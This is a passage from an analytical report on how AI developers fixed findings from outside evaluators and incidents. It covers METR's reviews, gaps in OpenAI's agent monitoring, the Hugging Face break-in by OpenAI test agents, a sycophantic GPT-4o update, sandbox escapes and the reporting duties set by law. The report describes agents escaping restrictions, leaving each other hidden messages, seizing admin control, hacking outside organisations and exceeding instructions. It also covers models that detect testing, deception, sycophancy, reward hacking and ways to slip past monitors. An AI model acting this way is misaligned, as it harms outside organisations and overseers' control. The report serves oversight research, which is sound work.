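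As in the gpt-oss review, a company can close findings of this kind by improving an argument without changing the model. To reduce the risk itself, METR recommended measures including incident tracking, further tests and filtering of training data. METR didn't say in its summary of the next review, in March 2026, whether Anthropic had followed these recommendations.

That next review (METR, 2026) covered Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In 2025, METR had suspected that Opus 4 could act on bad goals without spelling out its reasoning, which Anthropic's tests might not reveal. In 2026, its main disagreement was again about whether the tests would detect bad behaviour, this time because the model might recognise that it was being tested. METR pointed to some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It received one version of the report on 11 February and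 a revised one on 3 March, and its review of the revised version (METR, 2026) still names the same main disagreement.

Anthropic was able to revise its text in under three weeks, but nobody yet has a reliable way to test a model that knows it is being tested. Evaluators who spoke to NPR raised the same worry about models in general, and an OpenAI researcher has written that the industry is losing the ability to evaluate models that believe they are not being watched. This lack of knowledge explains the repeat finding at least as well as inattention does.

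METR also said that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is legitimate, but it became available only after the release. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but here too it accepted the conclusion partly because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. It recommended larger and more detailed surveys of staff who use the models. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and prepared an updated review. But METR (2026) noted that neither document applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that already existed, so even if Anthropic had accepted every correction, it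 would have had no reviewed argument about its strongest model.

### Inside OpenAI's monitoring system

One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent 21 July to 11 August 2026 at OpenAI, examining how it monitors the AI agents its own staff use. Both could read internal code and documents on devices that stayed on the premises, and could talk to some technical staff.

External evaluators found a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Another weakness could in principle have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass their restrictions and do anything the person running them was allowed to do. Two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. The evaluators also estimated that only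 about 75 to 94 percent of the traffic from agents based on OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

Before the evaluators published a summary on 22 October, OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified this. The patches could have taken between one and 93 days from the start of the exercise. AISI had also been unable to confirm OpenAI's repair of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards earlier in the year.

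The statement about patches doesn't cover everything the evaluators reported. Unmonitored traffic is a gap in coverage, which a company closes by extending its monitoring to more agents. OpenAI was already doing this during the exercise, and the evaluators assessed the system as it stood on or before the first day, so some of the gap may have closed without their influence. The exercise took place in the weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which gave the company its own strong reason to improve its monitoring.

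After the August exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. By contrast, in its review of four developers earlier in 2026, METR could assure readers that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions.

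### The cases side by side

| Case and main finding | When, relative to release | How severe | Related earlier finding | Response and time taken | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis: more errors on darker-skinned women | After | Unequal errors, in products with possible police uses | Same problem at three companies | New versions after 66, 189 and 190 days | Raji and Buolamwini |
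| ChatGPT Agent: two security flaws | After | Attacker could impersonate a user | None reported | Fixed within one business day | No outside check reported |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards: more than a dozen reports | Before and after two launches | Could contribute to mass harm | Each round of tests followed from the last | Several kinds of repair over about three months | AISI, by further testing |
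| Anthropic's classifiers: several ways around them | Before and after | Could contribute to serious misuse | At least one belonged to a wider class | Patches and one redesign, no times given | CAISI and AISI had continued access |
| Early Claude Opus 4: frequent deception | Before | Apollo advised against release | Staff had seen similar behaviour | Anthropic released a later version | Anthropic |
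| gpt-oss study: incomplete evidence | Before | 6 of 17 items urgent | None reported | 8 or 9 items adopted before release | METR, from the published study |
| gpt-oss: no clear criteria for High | Before, and again after | Urgent | Repeat of METR's own finding | Unpublished more than two months after release | METR |
| Anthropic's 2025 risk report: weak arguments | After | None that changed the conclusion | None reported | More than half of 23 issues gone by the final version | METR |
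| Opus 4.6 risk report: tests may miss bad behaviour | After | Weakened some claims | Similar doubt in 2025 | Text revised within 20 days, main disagreement remained | METR |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring: ways to avoid it | System already in use | Agents could hide their actions | None reported | Patched within 93 days, according to OpenAI | Nobody outside |

How quickly developers fixed a problem had little to do with whether it was found before or after release. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a day when the product was already on sale, but left METR's request for criteria open even though METR had made it before the launch. When the public is already using a vulnerable product, the developer is under pressure to fix it quickly. Before a launch, the release date can speed up small repairs but rule out large ones, as the 14-day rule did for gpt-oss.

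These cases provide almost no evidence about attention decay, because the table has only one precise repair time for an AI developer's safety flaw, which is one day.

Severity is also hard to compare because each evaluator used a different scale or none. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI was much more likely to act on items labeled urgent. The link between severity and action is less clear across the table as a whole. OpenAI repaired the two ChatGPT Agent flaws, which threatened individual users, within one business day. But it gave no repair times for the weaknesses in its safeguards against mass harm, so readers cannot tell which it fixed faster.

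Related findings seem to have helped developers fix problems when the same people saw them. AISI's testers brought each result back to the same engineers within about a week, and OpenAI used a collection of AISI's attacks to test its improved monitoring. In the face-analysis case, the audit found the same fault at three competing companies, so each one knew that a rival might announce a repair first. The doubt about Anthropic's tests came up twice and remained, which suggests that recognising a repeat finding is of limited use when nobody knows how to fix the problem.

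### Are technical flaws fixed faster than organisational ones?

After outside evaluations, OpenAI and Anthropic patched security flaws and retrained classifiers, but OpenAI didn't publish its thresholds, and METR repeatedly asked both companies for better evidence. A flaw in a program usually has an owner who can change it, and someone can test the result. Publishing a threshold requires agreement from managers, lawyers and researchers. Unlike a patch, it would also commit the company in future, when a promising new model might exceed the threshold just before its launch.

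The gpt-oss recommendations allow a rough check. OpenAI adopted 7 of the 13 about the technical work of bringing out capabilities and running tests, and 1 of the 4 others. If the type of recommendation made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would still occur by chance about a third of the time. The categories also match the distinction poorly, since one of the "technical" recommendations was that OpenAI clarify its assumptions about attackers.

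Developers sometimes act on non-technical findings and are sometimes slow to fix technical ones. Anthropic followed METR's advice to summarise some of the information it had redacted from its 2025 report, a disclosure decision that needed no engineering. Face++ and Microsoft took more than six months to repair a technical fault. A developer's response may therefore depend more on the size of the repair and the number of people who must agree to it than on whether the finding is technical.

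Who reported each case may matter just as much. Most of the quick technical repairs come from posts by developers, who have a reason to describe the flaws they have fixed. Most of the unresolved questions about evidence and criteria come from METR, which, as a reviewer, has a reason to describe the requests that developers declined. If OpenAI published all its unfixed technical flaws and METR published only the recommendations that companies had accepted, the same companies might appear quick at organisational repairs and slow at technical ones.

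### Who decides which cases become public

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. The companies choose whom to invite, and their contracts often determine what the evaluator may publish. Conrad Stosz of the evaluator Transluce called transparency in the field "quite poor overall". The agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026 cover future assessments and can't fill the gaps in earlier ones.

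If quick fixes are more likely to be made public than slow ones, the public record will overstate how quickly developers fix findings. Suppose that 60 percent of findings become public if the developer fixes them within a week, but only 10 percent if the repair takes longer. Readers who see 12 quick repairs and 2 slow ones would conclude that developers fix 86 percent of findings within a week. But there would have been about 20 of each (12 / 0.6 and 2 / 0.1), so the true share would be half. Nobody outside the companies knows the real publication rates.

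The face-analysis audit avoided most of this problem because the researchers tested products anyone could buy. They needed no permission to begin, publish or retest. But they could measure only what a customer could see. A customer could not have discovered, for example, that OpenAI was not monitoring some of its internal agents. Evaluators need a company's consent to examine its internal systems, and so far that consent has come with limits on what they may publish.

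After each engagement, evaluators could publish how many findings they submitted, how many the developer says it has fixed, and how many of those fixes they have retested. This would make the record more useful without revealing any weakness. For AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025, only the number of findings submitted is public, and only as "more than a dozen". The only public figure for the monitoring exercise is the number of fixes retested, which was zero when the evaluators published their summary.

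## What AI developers changed after incidents

A developer can rarely hide an incident that upsets its customers or damages another company, whereas a contract can keep an evaluator's finding private. As a result, more dates are public for the worst incidents than for most outside evaluations. Developers still write most of the accounts, with the benefit of hindsight.

### An update that flattered users

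On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Some staff who test new models by hand said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it.

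The managers who decided on the launch knew about the testers' doubts but gave more weight to users' positive response. That response was less independent as evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and then used similar ratings to judge whether the update was an improvement. A model could therefore score well by flattering users.

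By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The repair was quick partly because engineers could return to an older version before they understood the problem. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the rollback followed widespread complaints. OpenAI was also monitoring early usage, and the dates don't show whether the complaints or the monitoring mattered more.

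OpenAI also promised to start treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the metrics looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and let volunteers try some updates early. Outsiders can't confirm that a tester's doubts would now stop a launch, though they could check the rollback by using ChatGPT.

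In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general told OpenAI and other companies that they had not done enough about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Their letter, which cites at least six deaths, is evidence that officials thought the wider problem remained. It doesn't show that this fault came back, because it covers many companies' chatbots and some of the harm may have begun before the rollback.

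### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The table is based on the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
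| Late May | Agents in training were leaving each other messages in a shared software service and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected suspicious activity in the research network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the service, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, then rebuilt it with tighter controls |
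| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in, without knowing who was responsible | The next day OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | Staff stopped the test and connected its agents to the attack |

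California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs", and OpenAI's account contains examples of both. In May one team noticed the agents' behaviour, but the leaders who handled the security incident in July still did not see its significance. Ocasio's theory predicts this kind of failure when information travels through separate channels. On 27 June, by contrast, the on-call staff noticed the activity, investigated it, found the right test and decided to let it continue.

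OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in a shorter summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should" have.

The on-call staff's decision may have been more reasonable than it looks. They were watching a test in which agents were supposed to attack computers, so suspicious activity was less surprising than elsewhere. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts proved harmless. The timing may also have mattered, because 27 June was a Saturday, the alerts of 5 and 19 July came on Sundays, and there are usually fewer senior people to consult at weekends.

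Outsiders have checked this part of the story least. METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis of the attack, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins when the tests restarted, after the first alerts and repair. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings.

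### A lesson from another model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model designed to work alone for very long periods broke out of a restricted environment during limited internal use. The model spent an hour finding a way out, where earlier models had given up. It then posted its work on a public website, although its instructions were to post only to an internal channel.

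OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When engineers replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed as low severity. It then restored limited access.

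This response was fairly thorough because it dealt with the model's tendencies as well as the particular hole it had used. But as in the Texas City case, the lesson was not applied everywhere. OpenAI was not running its monitors on the ExploitGym tests, where other persistent models were working with fewer safeguards.

On 20 July, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, saying it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, its security staff linked OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face attack. The statement may well have been true of that model, but it would have badly misled readers who took it as a sign that OpenAI had its agents under control.

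### A narrow repair and a broad one

OpenAI repaired the same research environment twice in July. The first time, on 5 and 6 July, staff removed shared credentials from new work, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and reported a flaw to the software's maker. As a side effect, rebuilding the service erased the agents' message board. Agents had internet access again about a day after the tests restarted.

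The agents used a previously unknown flaw, so a more careful search for known flaws might not have stopped them. But OpenAI could have kept the tests paused, or disconnected the service from the internet, until someone had worked out why the agents kept trying to leave. Staff addressed a symptom close to the crash, where the theory of problemistic search predicts that firms will begin.

The second repair was much broader. On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research environment's outside connections, and it later removed the shared service altogether. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. The difference could be because another company had now suffered real harm, because the narrow repair had failed, or because executives were now receiving regular reports. All of these changed within two weeks, so we can't separate their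 effects in this case.

Some of the causes lay in the tests and in training. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. In training, agents had also sometimes earned rewards for getting around obstacles in ways that OpenAI had not intended.

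OpenAI says it is now building training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping. This training would address a cause that no network filter can, but it takes longer to implement than a block and is harder to test.

OpenAI also says its new monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring by studying this incident.

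### The first pause

On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI was checking other work case by case before resuming it. The pause did not cover all research, training or products, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*.

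Much of the response specified who must act and when. OpenAI extended monitoring to all tool-using training and tests of its stronger models. A severe alert would now page the safety, security and research teams, who would have to pause the work unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Under that rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have had to justify continuing.

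OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. This ongoing use of computing power makes the change substantial, but it also gives managers a reason to cut back on monitoring later.

OpenAI paused partly because of the attack and partly because it had concluded on 7 August that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have critical hacking abilities. That result might also have slowed a company that had suffered no incident, so the two weeks don't reliably measure what the attack changed.

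Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, thought the new measures would probably stop current agents from causing harm if OpenAI carried them out well. In comments quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, he said the key question was how the company would keep up as models improved.

### The escape of 20 September

About a month later, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. Its task was to identify a person from a set of clues, but its search tool was returning unrelated results. The agent found a gap in the network controls and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, so readers can compare the August measures with what happened.

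| Measure after the July attack | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|
| No single breach should be enough to give an agent internet access | One gap gave an agent limited access |
| Monitors cover all tool-using training of stronger models | An alert reached a human reviewer |
| Staff pause the work if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | The run did not stop automatically, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert |
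| Training discourages agents from getting around restrictions | The reward system correctly penalised the behaviour, but the agent had already done it |

The first repairs therefore helped with only part of the later incident. Detection was much better than in July, when agents had unauthorised internet access for 11 days before the alert that exposed them. Containment was not much better, because the network barrier had a gap and the automatic stop failed. If the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule to apply, staff took at least five times as long as it allowed. OpenAI says there was confusion about whether the run should have stopped, so the new rules for deciding who acts had evidently not yet become routine.

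OpenAI then abandoned training of the model involved and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This second pause was broader than the first, although the event that prompted it was far less harmful.

OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October after an 11-day pause and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This time it tested the repair before restarting, by having teams of its own agents try to escape. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents got out of their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses as well.

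In early July, OpenAI restarted two days after it found the service compromised, and it noticed only after an alert on 19 July that agents had got out again. In September it looked for the next failure itself, which is the clearest improvement in the sequence. The fix is still not fully verified, because OpenAI both ran the tests and reported the result. OpenAI also worded its conclusion cautiously, saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially" exploit while hiding from its monitors.

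One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its developers had fixed the underlying fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so most users went without the fix for about eight months. A list of closed findings would probably have counted the fault as fixed during that time.

### Incidents that surfaced months later

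After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing its models' past activity. On 25 September it disclosed that agents searching US government websites during the summer had exceeded their instructions. In one case, agents reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. In another, they found access keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education site, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

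Another case may be more serious. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026 (*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, International Business Times UK, 2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

For incidents like these, repair time is a poor measure of how long people were at risk. In July OpenAI began containing its agents within about a day of the alert, but agents had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 55 days before the containment of 20 July. A company that measures repair time from when it notices a problem can report an excellent figure even if it took months to notice. To shorten that delay, the company needs better monitoring or a quicker way to pass on what one team has seen,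 rather than faster repairs.

A third measure is how long it takes for an affected organisation to hear about an incident. The organisation may need to change passwords or check its own records, and it can't start until someone tells it, so it can stay exposed for weeks even if the developer fixes its own systems in a day.

### Did one company's incident prompt others to look?

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One firm's failure seems to have prompted others to search their records. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the attack had started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about scaling safely.

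The order of events alone does not establish the link. All these companies were testing models with similar abilities at about the same time, so several could have discovered escapes independently. Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during hacking tests, most involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore had, or would soon have had, a reason to investigate that did not depend on OpenAI.

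The attack may also have changed what companies published more than what they looked for. A company that already knew of an escape might have kept it private in June and disclosed it in August, when it would no longer be the only company disclosing one. Dated records of when each company began its search and who ordered it would show whether this happened.

The companies examined the same danger after a shared warning but reached different conclusions about pausing. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI announced its own pause four days later. Anthropic may have had better safeguards or a higher tolerance for the risk.

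### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and for public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from raising concerns, NPR reports. No court has ruled on these claims.

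Bonta described the attack as one of "80 known incidents". That figure counts losses of control that OpenAI allegedly reported to his office, not confirmed cyberattacks. It could reflect unusually poor control or an unusually thorough search, and nobody can tell which without knowing what counted as a loss of control and how many tests OpenAI ran.

OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said that since the attack it had published detailed reports, strengthened safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaving agents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures give some support to the first point, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI had earlier signs and continued testing.

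The fines alone might deter very little. The state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the fines would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people a statement misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court to order changes to the company's practices. Either could cost OpenAI far more than the fines.

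### Timing, severity and relatedness

The incidents at OpenAI are easier to compare than the outside evaluations, because the same company responded to all of them within 18 months.

| Incident | Earlier related warning | Harm | First response | What OpenAI did beyond the immediate problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, April 2025 | Testers' doubts before launch | Risk to users' mental health and decisions | Full rollback began three days after the rollout | Promised new tests and release rules |
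| Long-running model, first half of 2026 | None reported | Unauthorised public post | Paused access, dates not published | New tests, training and monitoring for that model |
| Alert of 27 June 2026 | Behaviour that a team saw in May | Internal intrusion | Let the test continue | Nothing reported |
| Compromised service, 5 July 2026 | The May and June signs | Internal service compromised | Took it offline the same day | Little, and tests restarted on 7 July |
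| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | All the signs above | Break-ins at other organisations | Stopped the test within about a day of the alert | Two-week pause, wider monitoring, new escalation rules |
| Escape of 20 September 2026 | The Hugging Face attack | Limited internet access, no damage reported | Stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert | Eleven-day pause and attacks on its own defences |

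Actual harm doesn't explain the pattern well. In both the alert of 27 June and the escape of 20 September, agents got past their limits without known damage to outsiders. Staff let the test continue after the June alert, but OpenAI stopped work on its best models after the September escape. The Hugging Face attack, which happened between the two, had shown what this kind of behaviour could lead to, so the September escape looked like an early stage of a similar disaster. Madsen and colleagues found the same tendency in airlines, which improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious.

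Other changes between June and September could have had the same effect. The new rules required staff to stop unless they had good reason to continue, the models were more capable, and politicians and journalists were watching. The comparison supports the idea that a related disaster makes people take near misses seriously, but it covers only two events.

Before the attack, the links between incidents had much less effect on OpenAI's response. By early July, OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet in training, scan a network during a test and take over a shared service, while a different model had escaped from its own restricted environment. These incidents suggested that persistent agents tend to look for a way around whatever blocks their task, but different teams had different parts of the evidence.

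The effect of timing is harder to judge. OpenAI responded faster after each successive alert from 19 July onwards, but there were only two, and the September event was simpler. In the GPT-4o case, doubts arose just before a launch and OpenAI overrode them. The July tests weren't tied to a public launch, but OpenAI still restarted them within two days, so there can evidently be pressure to continue even without a release date.

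### Publicity, lawsuits and politics

A company may respond to an incident because it is dangerous or because other people are angry about it. The dates show that some of these repairs were not reactions to existing public anger. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, when nobody outside the company knew about it, and contained its agents on 20 July, the day before it revealed its part in the attack. It also paused access to the long-running model without any public outcry.

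The possibility that OpenAI acted because it expected publicity is harder to rule out. By 20 July Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was in contact with OpenAI, so managers must have expected the story to come out. OpenAI made the narrow repair when there was no outside victim and the broad one when there was. That pattern fits a response to publicity and a response to greater harm equally well.

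Formal legal pressure mostly came later. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the last week of August, after the company had announced the first pause. California issued a subpoena in October and sued in November. The investigations therefore can't have started the repairs, but fear of them might have. They could also help keep the repairs in place, since lawyers will ask for records of what OpenAI did next.

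The second pause became public hours after OpenAI disclosed the incidents on government websites, which made it look like a reaction to bad news. OpenAI says training resumed 11 days after the pause began, which would put the start on 20 September, five days before those disclosures. But OpenAI also says it stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause "subsequently". The 11 days may count from that first stop, in which case the wider decision could have come at any time in those five days.

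Some lawmakers wanted AI companies to slow down, while President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a financial reason to launch new models quickly, but also to avoid another attack just before the sale.

The best test of whether publicity affects repairs would compare incidents that were equally dangerous but differed in whether outsiders knew about them. OpenAI may have such a set in the 80 or more cases it reportedly described to California. If it fixed the problems behind the private incidents as thoroughly as those behind the public ones, publicity would matter much less than it appears to.

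### When decay would become visible

Haunschild and colleagues found that drug companies' focus on safety faded after serious errors. It is too early to look for the same decline at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Only 17 weeks passed between the containment on 20 July and California's lawsuit in November, and attention had little chance to fade in that time because new events kept renewing it. The September escape was followed in October by METR and Redwood's report on OpenAI's internal monitoring.

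A decline in effort would count as decay only if the danger had not declined too. OpenAI might spend less than 20 percent on monitoring next year because its monitors have become more efficient. Checks before a restart could get shorter because engineers have automated them. Better signs of decay would be new types of work starting without monitoring, restarts happening before anyone has tried to break the repair, or staff taking increasingly long to act on severe alerts.

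OpenAI could use its existing records to measure whether staff keep meeting the 30-minute rule for severe alerts. If they met it for 90 percent of alerts at first and 60 percent later, about 30 alerts from each period would usually be enough to detect the change. At five severe alerts a month, collecting those 60 would take a year. The company would also have to count alerts that proved false, because people learn to stop responding after a run of false alarms.

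After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a launch. It has released many models in the eighteen months since, so a first assessment is now possible. A list of launches delayed or stopped because of testers' doubts would show whether OpenAI still applies the rule. The list would also need to include doubts that managers overruled, because an absence of delays might only mean that the models had improved.

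## What laws, company policies and assessor agreements require after a finding

OpenAI made its promise that testers' doubts could block a launch voluntarily, and it could drop the promise just as freely. Laws, published safety policies and contracts are usually harder to abandon. They can create four kinds of duty:

- A duty to report means telling someone about the problem.
- A duty to respond means stating what the company will do about it.
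- A duty to remedy means reducing the danger.
- A duty to prove the remedy means showing someone outside the team that the repair works.

A company can meet its duties to report a finding and answer questions about it without making anyone safer. In the running example, a safeguard misses hacking requests buried in long documents. The company could tell a regulator about the gap, reply to every question on time, and leave the safeguard as it is. Even when a company has a written duty to remedy the problem, repair records and retests are needed to show whether it did. Staff at BP's Texas City site decided they already met the company's written standard for preventing major accidents.

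### Deadlines in law

The laws are most specific about reporting. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Companies can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, that sets out how to comply. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Document | Requirement | Duty it serves |
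|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | First report within 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm | Report |
| EU code of practice | Updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days | Respond |
| California SB 53 | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report |
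| California SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Remedy, as far as the framework promises one |
| New York RAISE Act | Report within 72 hours | Report |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Proof, if auditors retest repairs |
| White House accord, September 2026 (voluntary) | Independent assessments of safety controls | Proof, if assessors retest repairs |

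The EU deadlines depend on the kind of harm, and a worse harm doesn't always have a shorter deadline. A company has twice as long to report a death as it has to report a serious cybersecurity breach, possibly because authorities can still limit the damage from a breach if they hear of it quickly.

These deadlines mostly apply after something has gone wrong. The evaluator's 20 June report that the safeguard failed in 18 of 20 attempts would probably trigger none of them. If a criminal later used the gap to attack a hospital and a patient died, the company would have ten days to report it under the EU code. Tying deadlines to harm has the same weakness as judging a near miss by its lucky outcome, because the danger was the same on both dates.

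The deadlines in the EU code and SB 53 also run from the day the company learns of the incident, so a company can meet them all even if it took months to notice the problem.

Gomez and colleagues explain that the EU code also requires companies that sign it to decide who is responsible for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and to give the results to the board or an equivalent body. The company can choose its own staff or outsiders to make the assessment. The findings therefore reach people who can delay a launch, although those people still have to decide what to do about them.

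California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, which may be small compared with the cost of delaying a valuable launch.

### What the companies' own frameworks promise

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so any duty to remedy a finding under that law depends on what the developer committed to in the framework. The developer can revise the framework if it publishes the changes and its reasons.

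OpenAI's policy, as revised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development.

This is a duty to remedy before a deadline, because the launch can't go ahead until the safeguards are sufficient. But OpenAI decides what counts as High and what counts as sufficient. In its review of gpt-oss, METR asked for public criteria for High, but its request went unanswered. If the criteria are private, outsiders can't tell whether a finding should have stopped a launch.

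Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful rival carries on. The drawback is that Anthropic's response to a finding now depends partly on the size of its lead as well as on how dangerous the problem is, so it could pause after one finding but continue development after an equally serious one because its lead had shrunk.

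The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses thresholds, called critical capability levels. When tests suggest that a model is approaching one, the company prepares a response. Before release, it reviews a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. As in METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, a company can strengthen a safety case by fixing the model or by improving the argument.

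All three frameworks focus mainly on what a model can do, so they deal less directly with faults in a company's own procedures. In August 2026 evaluators found two settings at OpenAI that could switch off monitoring for new agents. A company could have this flaw even if its models were far below every capability threshold.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

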